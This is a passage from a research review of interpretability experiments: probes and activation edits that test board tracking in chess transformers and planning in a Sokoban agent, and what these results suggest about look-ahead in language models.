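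Linear probes on the larger, 16-layer network identified the contents of a square with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on random weights. To test whether the network uses this information, Karvonen picked a piece that it was about to move and subtracted the probe's vector for that piece from the activations, without changing the written record. After the edit, 92.0% of the network's moves were legal on a board without the piece, up from 40.5%.

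Reconstructing the board takes up much of the network's depth. The probes reached their best accuracy only around layer 12 of 16, or layer 6 of 8 in the smaller network. If choosing a move requires a fully reconstructed board, few layers remain for working out what follows.

The reconstructed board is also less reliable than the probes suggest. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained 24 similar networks and tested them against a program that played legal moves chosen to provoke an illegal reply. Every network made illegal moves. One network, trained on 16 million human games, did so in about 38% of games that began with familiar moves, and in 86% of games that began with 30 random moves by each player.

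Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the board their probes read plays no causal role in most of these networks, which seems to conflict with the results of Karvonen's edits. The conflict may arise because their probes read the board from the last layer, where a network may already have finished using it.

The win rate of Karvonen's larger network against the weakest level of Stockfish also fell, from 69.6% to 16.7%, when games began with 20 random moves. Adding a vector associated with skilled players raised it to 43.2%, which suggests that unfamiliar positions don't fully explain the drop. Random moves resemble beginners' play, so the network may have been predicting that the players would keep playing badly. Tests of such networks on unfamiliar positions therefore need to separate a network's ability from the level of play it is imitating.

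Nobody appears to have published a causal test of future moves in a network trained on chess move sequences. Work on these networks, including the benchmark *Chess-World-Model* (2026), focuses on whether they track the current board. The patching experiment on T82 would be hard to repeat on them because they have no separate vector for the square h4. Karvonen's edits might be easier to adapt, with a probe for the player's move after next in place of the board probe.

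### Editing a plan in Sokoban

An experiment of this kind has worked in Sokoban, a game in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small maze and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error.

They trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible value for each. The probes did far better on the network's activations than on the plain input, a comparison the studies of Leela did not make. The predicted directions usually formed connected routes across the squares.

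Bush and colleagues then built levels that can be solved by either a short route or a longer one. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the start of the long one. They counted the edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. They repeated the test with random vectors of similar size.

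| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Random vectors | Route of a box | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is stronger evidence than damaging a network and watching the correct move become less likely, because the researchers chose a particular inferior plan in advance and the agent usually carried it out. In the published examples, the probes also showed the internal plan changing to the long route. However, the researchers renewed the "never" marks at every step, so some of the effect may come from repeatedly steering the agent away from the short route.

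The agent's design also makes planning easier than Leela's does. It runs its layers three times before every action and carries its internal state forward to the next. When the researchers made it wait five steps, the plan the probes read from it improved. Leela makes only one pass through its 15 layers and starts afresh with every position. Planning may not require these loops, however, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of it in a Sokoban network without them.

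No one appears to have edited a plan in Leela in this way. In one of the closest chess interventions, Lin and colleagues changed features of the current board in BT4, such as which squares a rook guards. In another, *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) added fixed vectors to an older Maia network and made the solutions of fork, pin and skewer puzzles about 1.5 times as probable. They fitted the vectors only to the immediate move.

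A chess version of the Sokoban experiment could use positions with two winning lines that begin with different moves. Researchers would edit Leela's activations to favour the third move of the line it is less likely to play, without editing the activations on the squares of either first move, and check whether it switches to that line's first move. Jenner and colleagues' probe makes this harder because it compares the vectors of two squares, so it provides no single vector to add for "the rook goes to h4".

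### What carries over to language models

Jenner and colleagues limit their claim to Leela's performance on their puzzles and draw no conclusion about language models. Leela receives the whole board and chooses a move in a single pass, so any look-ahead has to happen within that pass. A language model runs one pass per token, and each pass can use the text written so far. It can therefore write out a line of play, find a problem and try another. A language model that plans well in writing may do little look-ahead within a pass.

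Leela also has an obvious place to store information about a future move, because the square where the move will land has its own vector from the first layer. A language model has no such vector for a word it has not yet written. The finding that T82 stores information about the third move on that move's target square therefore does not show where a language model would store a planned word.

The chess results do show that a transformer can acquire information about later steps when its training rewards only the current one, though not how common this is. Evidence about language models has to come from experiments on them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes "some evidence" of limited planning ahead in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. This evidence comes from attribution graphs, which trace how a model's internal features influence one another and its output.

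The methods also apply to text, but they are harder to use there. The chess researchers could choose puzzles with one correct line and check a probe against that line. Most sentences have many acceptable continuations, so an experimenter first has to find out which one the model was going to write.
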